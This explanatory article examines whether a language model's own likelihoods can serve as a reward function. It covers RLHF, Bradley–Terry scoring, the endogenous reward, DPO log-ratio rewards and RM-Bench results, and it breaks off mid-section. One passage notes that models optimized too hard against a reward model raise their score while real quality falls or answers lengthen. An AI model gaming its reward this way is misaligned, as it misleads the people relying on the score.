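# Language models as implicit reward functions: what a model's own likelihoods say about which answers are better

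## How a language model can score an answer

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to any piece of text. Developers mostly use these probabilities to generate text, one fragment at a time, but they can also use them to rank existing texts, because one of two answers to a question will usually be more probable than the other. Training a chatbot requires many such rankings. Companies have usually bought them from human annotators and trained a second model to imitate the annotators' choices, which is slow and expensive. Several research groups have therefore proposed ranking answers by the language model's own probabilities. A quality score computed this way, without an added output layer, is called an implicit reward.

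Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict text already contains a general-purpose measure of quality, which can replace one trained on human preferences. In the experiments in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), however, implicit rewards relied on surface features of wording and often ranked unseen answers less accurately than a conventional reward model did. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Li and colleagues start from the probability of an answer under one model, while Razin and colleagues study how much that probability changes when the model is trained on preferences, and these two quantities can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

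### Tokens, probabilities and length

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a prompt x, an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and a model π:

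log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer.

An answer's length strongly affects its log-likelihood. No probability exceeds 1, so no logarithm in the sum exceeds 0, and each further token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Ten tokens with a probability of one half each make a text with a probability of about one in a thousand, and twenty make one with a probability of about one in a million. A short answer therefore has an advantage unrelated to its quality, although a long answer in predictable words can still score higher than a short one in surprising words. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this automatic penalty for length, but predictable padding raises the average.

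An answer's score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large text collection. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests. In *Lecture 1* of a course on this further training, Lambert gives both kinds the same prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both give the correct name, but they make different continuations probable, so the same answer can have quite different log-likelihoods under the two models.

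### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The conventional way to bring human judgement into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe that became standard around the time of ChatGPT's release. Developers first tune a base model on roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. They then train a reward model on human comparisons of answers. Finally, they adjust the tuned model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

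Each comparison is a preference pair, in which an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The first answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the second says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, which becomes the chosen answer, and the second becomes the rejected answer.

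To get from such choices to numerical scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so any part of a score that depends only on the prompt cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Implicit rewards rely on this more than once, because their formulas tend to contain a prompt-only term that is hard to compute.

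Developers build an explicit reward model by taking a trained language model and adding a small output layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, removed the layer that produces token probabilities to do this. Training then minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs of chosen and rejected answers, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

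In the last step the developers look for the model π that does best on this objective:

maximise: average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers sampled from π. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets π move further from π₀ to get a higher reward.

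The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people want. According to Lambert, when a model is optimized too hard against that approximation, the score tends to keep rising while actual quality falls, or the answers grow longer because longer answers score higher. The difference of log-likelihoods inside the penalty, taken for a single answer and multiplied by β, also serves as a quality score called the log-ratio reward, which researchers derive from the RLHF objective.

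By 2026, training recipes had gained many more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and much of the "human" feedback came from AI systems. Replacing human labels with a model's output is therefore already common. The proposal to use a model's own likelihoods goes further because it also removes the trained reward model.

### Checking a score against human judgement

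The usual test of a reward score is ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the answer known to be better gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, and random guessing gets 50%. The measure ignores how far apart the two scores are. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on several older collections of human preferences reaches a maximum of between 60% and 70% because the annotators disagree with one another.

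RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models, and its core consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer:

| Section | Pairs | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | An answer from a strong model against one from a weak model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A good answer against one that looks good but misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer; in 250 pairs, a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
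| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with errors |

"Human-preferred" here usually means that a person agreed one answer was better, and seldom that a group of people chose it freely, because Lambert and colleagues built most of the pairs semi-automatically and then had people verify them. Some pairs also contain clues unrelated to quality. The 447 mathematics pairs set human-written solutions against faulty ones from a language model, so a score could separate them by authorship without detecting the error. The benchmark's designers also kept chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, to stop reward models from succeeding by favouring longer answers. This precaution is sensible for conventional reward models, but it can give log-likelihood an advantage because log-likelihood already favours short texts.

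*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how style affects the scores that reward models give. It has 1,327 prompts (529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat), and for most of them GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. The two answers can differ very little. In one example, the first answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the second wrongly says quantum entanglement. A reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

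Each right and each wrong answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison Easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style, Normal when the styles match, and Hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in their 2024 tests, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where random guessing would score 50%.

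These labels assume a scorer that favours long, formatted answers, whereas log-likelihood favours shorter ones. In the chat section, concise right answers average 40 tokens and elaborate wrong ones average 489, so a score that only favoured short texts would do very well on Hard and very badly on Easy. For implicit rewards, the Normal column and the gap between Easy and Hard are therefore more informative than the Hard figure alone.

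Both benchmarks are becoming dated. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. A more basic worry is that ranking accuracy may not predict how useful a reward is in training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with language models that other researchers had trained on the same preference data. They found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the language models' later performance, against 0.21 for RewardBench, but neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. A good ranking score is therefore only weak evidence that a reward will be useful in training.

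### One pair of answers, three scores

An example shows how much the implicit rewards can differ. Suppose a prompt has two candidate answers, A with 10 tokens and B with 20, and we have both a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, base model | −12 | −30 | |
| Log-likelihood, tuned model | −11 | −24 | A |
| The same, per token | −1.1 | −1.2 | A |
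| Log-ratio (tuned minus base) | +1 | +6 | B |
| Probability of "Yes" as a verdict | 0.4 | 0.7 | B |

A has a higher log-likelihood than B. The tuned model assigns A about 440,000 times the probability of B, and A still scores higher after correcting for length, though by a smaller margin.

The log-ratio measures how much tuning changed each answer's probability. Tuning multiplied A's probability by a little under 3 and B's by about 400, so B ranks first. With a scale β of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap of 0.5 to a probability of about 0.62 that a judge would prefer B. Applying the same scale and formula to the tuned model's log-likelihoods instead gives a probability of about 0.79 that the judge would prefer A.

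The last row scores each answer by asking the model to judge it. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) show a model the question and one answer, tell it to reply only "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer is good, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Here B scores highest by a clear margin.

These scores can disagree without any error in the arithmetic because they measure different things. Log-likelihood measures how expected an answer's wording is, the log-ratio measures how much tuning changed that likelihood, and the verdict probability is the probability of a single word after a different prompt. Anyone who says "the model prefers A" is relying on one of these measures and needs a reason for choosing it.

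### The argument in four premises

The case for using a model's likelihoods in place of human labels rests on four premises.

1. Likelihoods yield a ranking of answers. For any one score this is plain arithmetic, but the example above has yielded two opposite rankings, so a defender must also say which score to use. Li and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for what they call the endogenous reward, which for a whole answer amounts to its log-likelihood plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

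2. The ranking agrees with human judgement, and does so for reasons beyond style and length. High accuracy on a benchmark is not enough if short answers, or answers in a familiar format, happen to be the right ones there.

3. The ranking is stable enough to count as the model's own preference. A numerical score cannot run in circles while the prompt stays fixed, so the test is whether the order survives a harmless rewording of the question or the answers. Humans set no perfect standard here: *Lecture 8* of the same RLHF course notes that people's preferences drift, depend on framing and sometimes do run in circles. A laboratory that only wants cheap labels might shrug at this premise. Anyone who says that the model has preferences cannot.

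4. Training on the ranking improves models instead of amplifying their errors. Li and colleagues say they have proved that it helps, under assumptions about the text the model learned from. The obvious fear is that a model rewarded for what it already finds probable will become more confident in its mistakes along with everything else.

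## The probability of the answer itself

The simplest implicit reward is the log-likelihood of the answer. Li and colleagues gave a mathematical defence of it in June 2025, arguing that next-token training also recovers the goals of the people who wrote the training text. The algebra holds up well. Most of the doubts concern the argument's starting assumption and the experiments meant to support their claim.

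### From text to a reward function

In this argument, writing is a series of decisions. At each step the writer has a context s, which is the prompt and the tokens so far, and picks a next token a. Adding a to s gives a new context s′. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out that this description includes every part of a standard reinforcement learning problem except the reward.

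Inverse reinforcement learning fills that gap by inferring a reward from an expert's recorded behaviour. It looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be close to the best possible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse method suits tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to write a scoring rule for. In Li and colleagues' version, the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and the text is their recorded behaviour.

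Li and colleagues assume that these writers choose tokens to earn a high total reward while keeping some variety in what they write. A number α sets how much the variety counts. Standard theory then gives the probability that such a writer picks token a:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α), summing over every possible next token a′

The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the reward for choosing token a in context s plus the value of the context that results. The value of a context, V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α), is a smoothed maximum of Q over the possible next tokens.

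The formula for π is the softmax with Q in place of the logits. Li and colleagues prove that the objective for finding the Q that best explains a fixed collection of text simplifies to exactly α times the log-likelihood of that text. Next-token training already maximises this log-likelihood, so the logits of a fully trained model are a solution to the inverse problem and can be used as Q.

That leaves the reward. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), the reward must be r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), a rearrangement known as the inverse soft Bellman operator. Rewriting Q in terms of probabilities gives the endogenous reward of a single token:

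r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

In a whole answer, the value subtracted at one token is the value added at the next, so the intermediate values cancel. The value after the last token is zero. For a prompt x and an answer y, only this remains:

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

Here is the calculation for an invented answer of three tokens, with α = 1:

| Token | log π | V before | V after | Reward |
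|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Second | −2.0 | 3 | 4 | −3.0 |
| Third | −0.5 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Whole answer | −3.5 | | | 1.5 |

The total of 1.5 is the log-likelihood of −3.5 plus the starting value of 5. The starting value depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer to that prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks those answers exactly as log-likelihood does.

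A separate group, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derived the same equivalence for models fine-tuned on example answers.

### Theorem 1

Suppose that the writers follow a policy πᴱ that is optimal for some true reward r*, and that the trained model π only approximates πᴱ. Theorem 1 limits how far the preferences implied by the model can be from the true ones. For any two answers A and B of up to H tokens:

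|P*(A preferred to B) − P(A preferred to B)| ≤ (αH / 2) × ε

P* is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the true reward, and P is the one computed from the endogenous reward. The error ε is the largest gap between log πᴱ(a | s) and log π(a | s) over all contexts and tokens. A model that predicts the writers almost perfectly also comes close to reproducing their preferences, with a margin of error proportional to the length of the answers.

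The guarantee is weak because ε measures the worst case. With α = 1 and answers of 200 tokens, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. To keep the error below 0.1, the model would have to match the writers' probability for every token in every context to within about 0.1%. Rare tokens make this practically impossible. If writers use a token once in a billion times in a given context and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, ε is at least about 6.9.

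A loose bound does not make the reward a bad one, since errors on different tokens may partly cancel. It does mean that the support for the endogenous reward has to come from experiments. (Theorem 2, about training on this reward, uses the same ε.)

### Frequent text and approved text

Even with ε at zero, the theorem only recovers the reward for which the writers are optimal. What that means is easiest to see with α = 1, where the Bradley–Terry formula reduces to a ratio of probabilities:

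P*(A preferred to B) = πᴱ(A | x) / (πᴱ(A | x) + πᴱ(B | x))

If writers produce answer A three times as often as answer B, the theory implies that a judge prefers A 75% of the time. The whole case depends on this link between how often people write something and how much they approve of it. The link comes from the assumption that writers are near-optimal, not from the proof. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the conditions of the result.

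The link between an answer's probability and its quality can fail in several ways. A popular misconception can be more frequent than the truth. People also write to sell, to provoke or to fill a page. And log-likelihood scores one particular wording, so a correct answer scores lower if there are many ways to phrase it. Suppose 60% of writers answer a question correctly, spread evenly over 60 phrasings, while 10% give the same wrong answer in the same words. The wrong answer is then ten times as probable as any single correct phrasing.

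The derivation doesn't depend on the quality of the text, either. A model trained entirely on spam would also have an endogenous reward, and spam would be close to optimal under that reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, where they say that a model might reward text that fits its learned patterns but is false or harmful.

The assumption that the training text comes from experts is easier to defend when someone has selected the text. Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100,000 example answers to instructions, and people who write such answers can more reasonably be called experts than everyone who has posted on the internet. But selecting good examples requires human judgement about quality, so it brings back some of the supervision that the endogenous reward was supposed to replace.

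Another difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Adding a constant to every logit in one context leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine that constant. In the three-token example, adding 2 to every logit in the second context raises its value from 3 to 5. The token rewards change from 1, −3 and 3.5 to −1, −1 and 3.5, but the total is still 1.5. The ambiguity is harmless for the total score of an answer, but it matters when someone uses the token rewards separately or weights them unequally, as Li and colleagues did in their ranking tests.

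### Ranking tests

For these tests Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared its endogenous reward with trained reward models and with methods that ask the same Qwen model for a verdict. The results on RM-Bench, in per cent, were:

| | Endogenous reward | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | Best verdict method |
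|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics | 56.7 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Code | 53.2 | 54.5 | 36.8 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 89.0 | 70.7 |
| Normal | 74.4 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Reported average | 70.2 | 70.1 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward's reported lead over Skywork, 70.2 to 70.1, is too small to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that it outperforms the best trained reward models. Which one leads also depends on how the scores are averaged. If the four subject areas count equally, as in the published averages for the trained models, the endogenous reward leads by 71.5 to 70.1. If every prompt counts equally, Skywork leads by 72.1 to 70.3. The reported 70.2 is close to the endogenous reward's per-prompt average, so the published comparison appears to mix the two methods. Still, matching a dedicated reward model of similar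 size would be impressive for a score that needs no further training.

The trained model scores higher in mathematics, code and safety, and the endogenous reward's average depends on its chat score. This may be because of how Liu and colleagues built the benchmark. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and an inserted error may well show up as an improbable word. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Both are unedited outputs of the same model, and the endogenous reward distinguishes them only slightly better than chance.

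On Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy falls to 49.4%, which is 37.5 points below its accuracy on Easy pairs. Skywork's gap is 42.4 points, so the endogenous reward is about as sensitive to style as the trained model it is meant to replace. The best verdict method had a gap of only 13 points.

On a second benchmark, Multifaceted-Bench, which covers a wide range of individual user preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best verdict method.

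Li and colleagues also tested whether instructions can steer the score. They used four collections of answer pairs, reflecting academic, business, literary and entertainment preferences. Before each question, they put a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) for one of these domains. Every prompt worked best on its own domain, with accuracies of 76.9%, 69.2%, 63.0% and 72.1%. Accuracy could fall far below chance with a mismatched prompt, as when the entertainment prompt scored 30.4% on academic pairs.

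Steering therefore works, which is useful for anyone who wants a judge with particular preferences. Its success also shows how much the ranking depends on the prompt. The score measures how well an answer fits the text that precedes it, so a developer who wants the score to reflect certain preferences may first have to describe them in the prompt.

### Length and the weighting of early tokens

The Easy and Hard results are puzzling at first, because log-likelihood favours short answers and so ought to do better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. The explanation begins in an appendix, where Li and colleagues state that they did not use the plain sum. They multiplied the reward of each token by a weight that shrinks along the answer, on the grounds that early tokens influence everything after them:

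score = Σ max(0.93^(h−1), 0.03) × r(token h)

The first token counts in full, each later one counts 7% less than the one before until the fiftieth, and every token from there on counts 3% as much as the first. This weighting removes most of the penalty for length. In RM-Bench's chat section, the elaborate wrong answers are on average about 12 times as long as the concise right ones, but their weights add up to only twice as much, about 27 against 13.5.

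This explains why short answers have no advantage, but not why elaborate ones do. A likely reason is that instruction-tuned models usually write detailed, formatted answers themselves, so they give the opening of such an answer a high probability, and the score depends mostly on the opening. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The weighting also takes the experiment outside the theory, because Theorem 1 covers only the plain sum. With unequal weights, the intermediate values V no longer cancel, and the score depends on the arbitrary constants in the logits. In the three-token example, the weighted score is 1.24 with the original logits and 1.10 after the shift, although both sets of logits give identical probabilities. The weights also differ between benchmarks. For Multifaceted-Bench, Li and colleagues used 0.95 with no minimum, so the hundredth token counted for less than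 1% as much as the first.

Liu and colleagues tested the unweighted sum on four models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Scored by log-likelihood alone, the models reached between 44.6% and 54.4% on RM-Bench, with a mean of 50.1%, which is chance. When Liu and colleagues also took into account the log-likelihood under the model from which training had started, the range rose to between 57.5% and 62.1%. Lambert and colleagues likewise saw clear drops on RewardBench when they scored ten DPO models without the starting model, even though that benchmark's chosen answers are shorter, which should help log-likelihood. These results suggest that the weighting may matter a great deal, but the models were not Qwen, so the results don't show what the unweighted sum would have scored in Li and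 colleagues' test.

The more common way to correct for length is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, as *SimPO* (2024), a method for training on preference pairs, does. This correction alone does not make log-likelihood a good measure of answer quality. *SimPO* cites a concurrent finding that existing DPO-trained models, despite extensive training on preferences, rank answers no better than chance by average log-likelihood. Li, Vu and colleagues correct for length by subtracting the log-likelihood under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning.

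### Preference training in the tested model

Li and colleagues' central claim concerns models trained only to predict text, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had further training. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), its developers first fine-tuned it on over a million example answers, keeping only those that all their automatic scorers rated flawless. They then applied DPO to about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers, using both human and automated review. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model trained on pairs that people and automated systems had labelled for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

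This training leaves direct traces in the log-likelihood. For the RLHF objective described earlier, the model π that does best satisfies

log π(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model, r is the reward used in training, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Real training only approximates this solution. But to the extent that it succeeds, the tuned model's log-likelihood includes the trained reward as one of its terms. Ranking answers with such a model and finding that it agrees with human judgement is then partly a test of how well the earlier preference training worked.

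The proof has a related gap, because it applies to logits that maximise the log-likelihood of a body of text, and preference training moves the logits away from that maximum. So the score is "training-free" only in the sense that Li and colleagues did no training of their own. A base model would test their claim much more cleanly, but they report no ranking results for one. They described their experiments as initial and promised more in later versions, but the paper's public record lists only the first version.

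### Why the most probable text is often dull

Even if all these problems were solved and a model imitated good human writing perfectly, its most probable text would still not be its best, or even typical of what people write. Similarly, if a biased coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet almost every real run is a mix of heads and tails, because there are so many mixed sequences.

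The same is true of writing. People regularly choose words that a reader could not have guessed, since otherwise the reader would learn nothing new. A text that always uses the most predictable word is like the sequence of 100 heads. It tends to be generic and often becomes repetitive, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict again.

This is consistent with earlier research. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which human ratings of a text rise with its probability up to a point and then fall. One of them places that point near the entropy of human writing, the average surprise in text that people produce. Log-likelihood should therefore be good at rejecting garbled or irrelevant answers, but it is much less suited to choosing the best of several fluent ones, which a reward has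 to do once a model writes well.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, measured the effect in open-ended writing. They fine-tuned a model on high-quality texts, had it generate 10,000 pieces, and asked three other language models to mark the exceptional sentences. Under the fine-tuned model, the marked sentences had an average log-likelihood per token of −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.08 of ordinary sentences. When the researchers selected the sentences with the highest average log-likelihood in each piece, taking as many as the judges had marked, they recovered only 20.7% of the marked sentences. They call this preference for predictable text "triviality bias". Because the judges were also language models, human readers might have picked different sentences.

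In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection about reasoning. They accept the derivation of the endogenous reward but argue that the reward measures statistical likelihood and does not capture whether an argument is logically sound. A wrong step in a familiar form can then score higher than a correct but unusual one.

Tan and colleagues show that in a large sample of texts from an RLHF-trained model, the average of log π is close to a fixed number. By the formula above, log π is the sum of log π₀ and r/β, apart from a constant (Tan and colleagues leave the prompt out of their analysis). Since the average of this sum is nearly fixed, samples with a higher average reward must be less probable under the model as it was before RLHF. Tan and colleagues confirmed this trade-off with artificial data and with openly available RLHF-trained models.

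The result concerns averages over many texts, so it does not predict which of two particular answers will have the higher log-likelihood. But it shows that two large samples can differ clearly in reward and still have almost the same average log π under the tuned model, because the difference in log π₀ offsets the difference in reward. Subtracting log π₀ from log π would reveal the difference in reward.

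## The change in an answer's probability after training

The log-ratio reward is an answer's log-likelihood under a further-trained model minus its log-likelihood under a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived this score from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization* and built the DPO training method on it. The score is more closely linked to human judgement than plain log-likelihood is, because in its original use it measures a change caused by human labels. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that a model had preferences before anyone supplied labels.

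### From the RLHF objective to a score

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from the reference model π₀, has an exact solution in principle. For each prompt, multiply the reference probability of every possible answer by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the new probabilities sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y′ | x) × exp(r(x, y′) / β)

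To check that no other model does better, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best choice.

Rafailov and colleagues then solved this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × [log π*(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

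Z(x) sums over every possible answer, so computing it is infeasible in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The remaining part, β × [log π − log π₀], is the log-ratio reward.

Here is an invented case with three possible answers and β = 0.1:

| Answer | True reward | Probability before training | Probability after training | Log-ratio reward |
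|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.053 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.047 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.097 |

Each log-ratio reward is 0.053 below the true reward, so the differences between answers are exactly right. Log-likelihood under the trained model would rank the three answers in reverse order. Answer A has the lowest reward, but it was so much more probable than the others before training that it is still the most probable afterward.

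DPO puts the log-ratio in place of r in the usual loss for reward models:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)])

Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-likelihood up and the rejected answer's down, and the push is stronger when the current scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so the chosen answer can even become less probable during training, as long as the rejected answer's log-likelihood falls further.

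The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a model π that expresses it in this form, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. In theory, a log-ratio can therefore represent everything that an explicit reward model can. The proof does not guarantee that training on a limited number of pairs will find that π.

### Whose preference the score contains

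Conversely, for almost any two models, there is some reward for which the second is the ideal RLHF-trained version of the first. If a developer fine-tunes a model on French novels, the log-ratio will be higher for French prose, although nobody has expressed a preference for it. The log-ratio measures what training changed, so it reflects human preferences only to the extent that the training did.

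After DPO on human-labelled pairs, it does reflect them. The score then generalises the annotators' choices to new answers, which is useful, but somebody has already paid for the labels. (The same subtraction can also compare one model under two different prompts, which requires no training.)

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe more exactly what such training recovers. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution p* over answers and prefers A to B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). Li and colleagues' argument leads to the same ratio when α = 1, but with the distribution of human writing in place of p*. For an annotator who follows this rule, ideal DPO training leads to

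π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p*(y)^(1/β)

and the log-ratio reward equals log p*, apart from a constant. Dumoulin and colleagues also consider an annotator who judges how much better an answer is than its fluency under the reference model would suggest. In that case, ideal DPO training makes π itself equal to p*, so the tuned model's plain log-likelihood describes the annotator's distribution. The two assumptions can produce exactly the same choices between answers. The preference data alone therefore cannot settle which score, log-ratio or log-likelihood, represents what the annotator likes.

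The rule can also favour short sentences even when the model almost always produces long ones. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator who likes long sentences by training a small language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. When this annotator chose by the ratio of probabilities, it picked sentences of at most 20 tokens over sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens cut that figure to about 5%.

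Disagreement among annotators causes a different problem. In another simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the researchers pool their choices without recording who made them. A model trained as if all the choices came from one person learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wants. Similarly, a model trained on the pooled choices of two simulated annotators, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones, produced many medium-length sentences. A log-ratio reward learned from many annotators may likewise represent a preference that none of them has.

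### Comparing a chatbot with its base model

Many developers publish both an instruction-tuned model and its base model, so anyone can compute a log-ratio between them without further training. But this log-ratio reflects the combined effect of everything the developers did after the initial training on text, including fine-tuning on example answers and any preference training.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, used this log-ratio to detect machine-written text. They reasoned that developers train chatbots to earn high rewards, so chatbot text should score higher than human text. They scored each text without a prompt and tested the method on DetectRL, a benchmark of human and machine writing. The results below are from the part of DetectRL that covers several subject domains. They are given as AUROC, the chance that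 a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio, Llama-3.2-1B tuned and base | 98.0 |
| Log-likelihood, Llama-3.2-1B tuned only | 79.4 |
| Log-ratio, Gemma-2-2B tuned and base | 84.7 |
| Log-likelihood, Gemma-2-2B tuned only | 74.8 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, an explicit reward model | 51.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an explicit reward model | 45.5 |

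The Llama pair averaged 91.8 across all the benchmark's tasks and measures, higher than every other method Liu, Huang and colleagues tried. The Gemma pair averaged 77.1, slightly below an existing detector that used the same two models.

The explicit reward models in the table rank answers by quality well but are nearly useless as detectors. If the log-ratio mostly measured the same kind of quality, it should have done about as badly. It more likely measures how closely a text resembles a chatbot's prose. The Llama pair did especially well on text from a related model, Llama-2-70B, with an AUROC of 99.4%. Its AUROC dropped to 85.4% when a language model had polished the human texts.

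Ranking answers by the score from such a pair of models may favor those that sound like a chatbot. The problem should be smaller when chatbots wrote both answers, but Liu, Huang and colleagues did not test the score on answer pairs.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes the log-ratio as a sum over tokens, where each term is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token. A term can be positive or negative, so an extra token does not automatically lower the score the way it lowers log-likelihood. The total still tends to drift as a text gets longer, and the best cut-off between human and machine text changed roughly in proportion to length.

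### Explicit and implicit reward models on the same data

If a log-ratio can express any reward, we might expect a DPO-trained model to rank answers as well as an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference collections, then measured ranking accuracy on new pairs from that collection and on five other collections.

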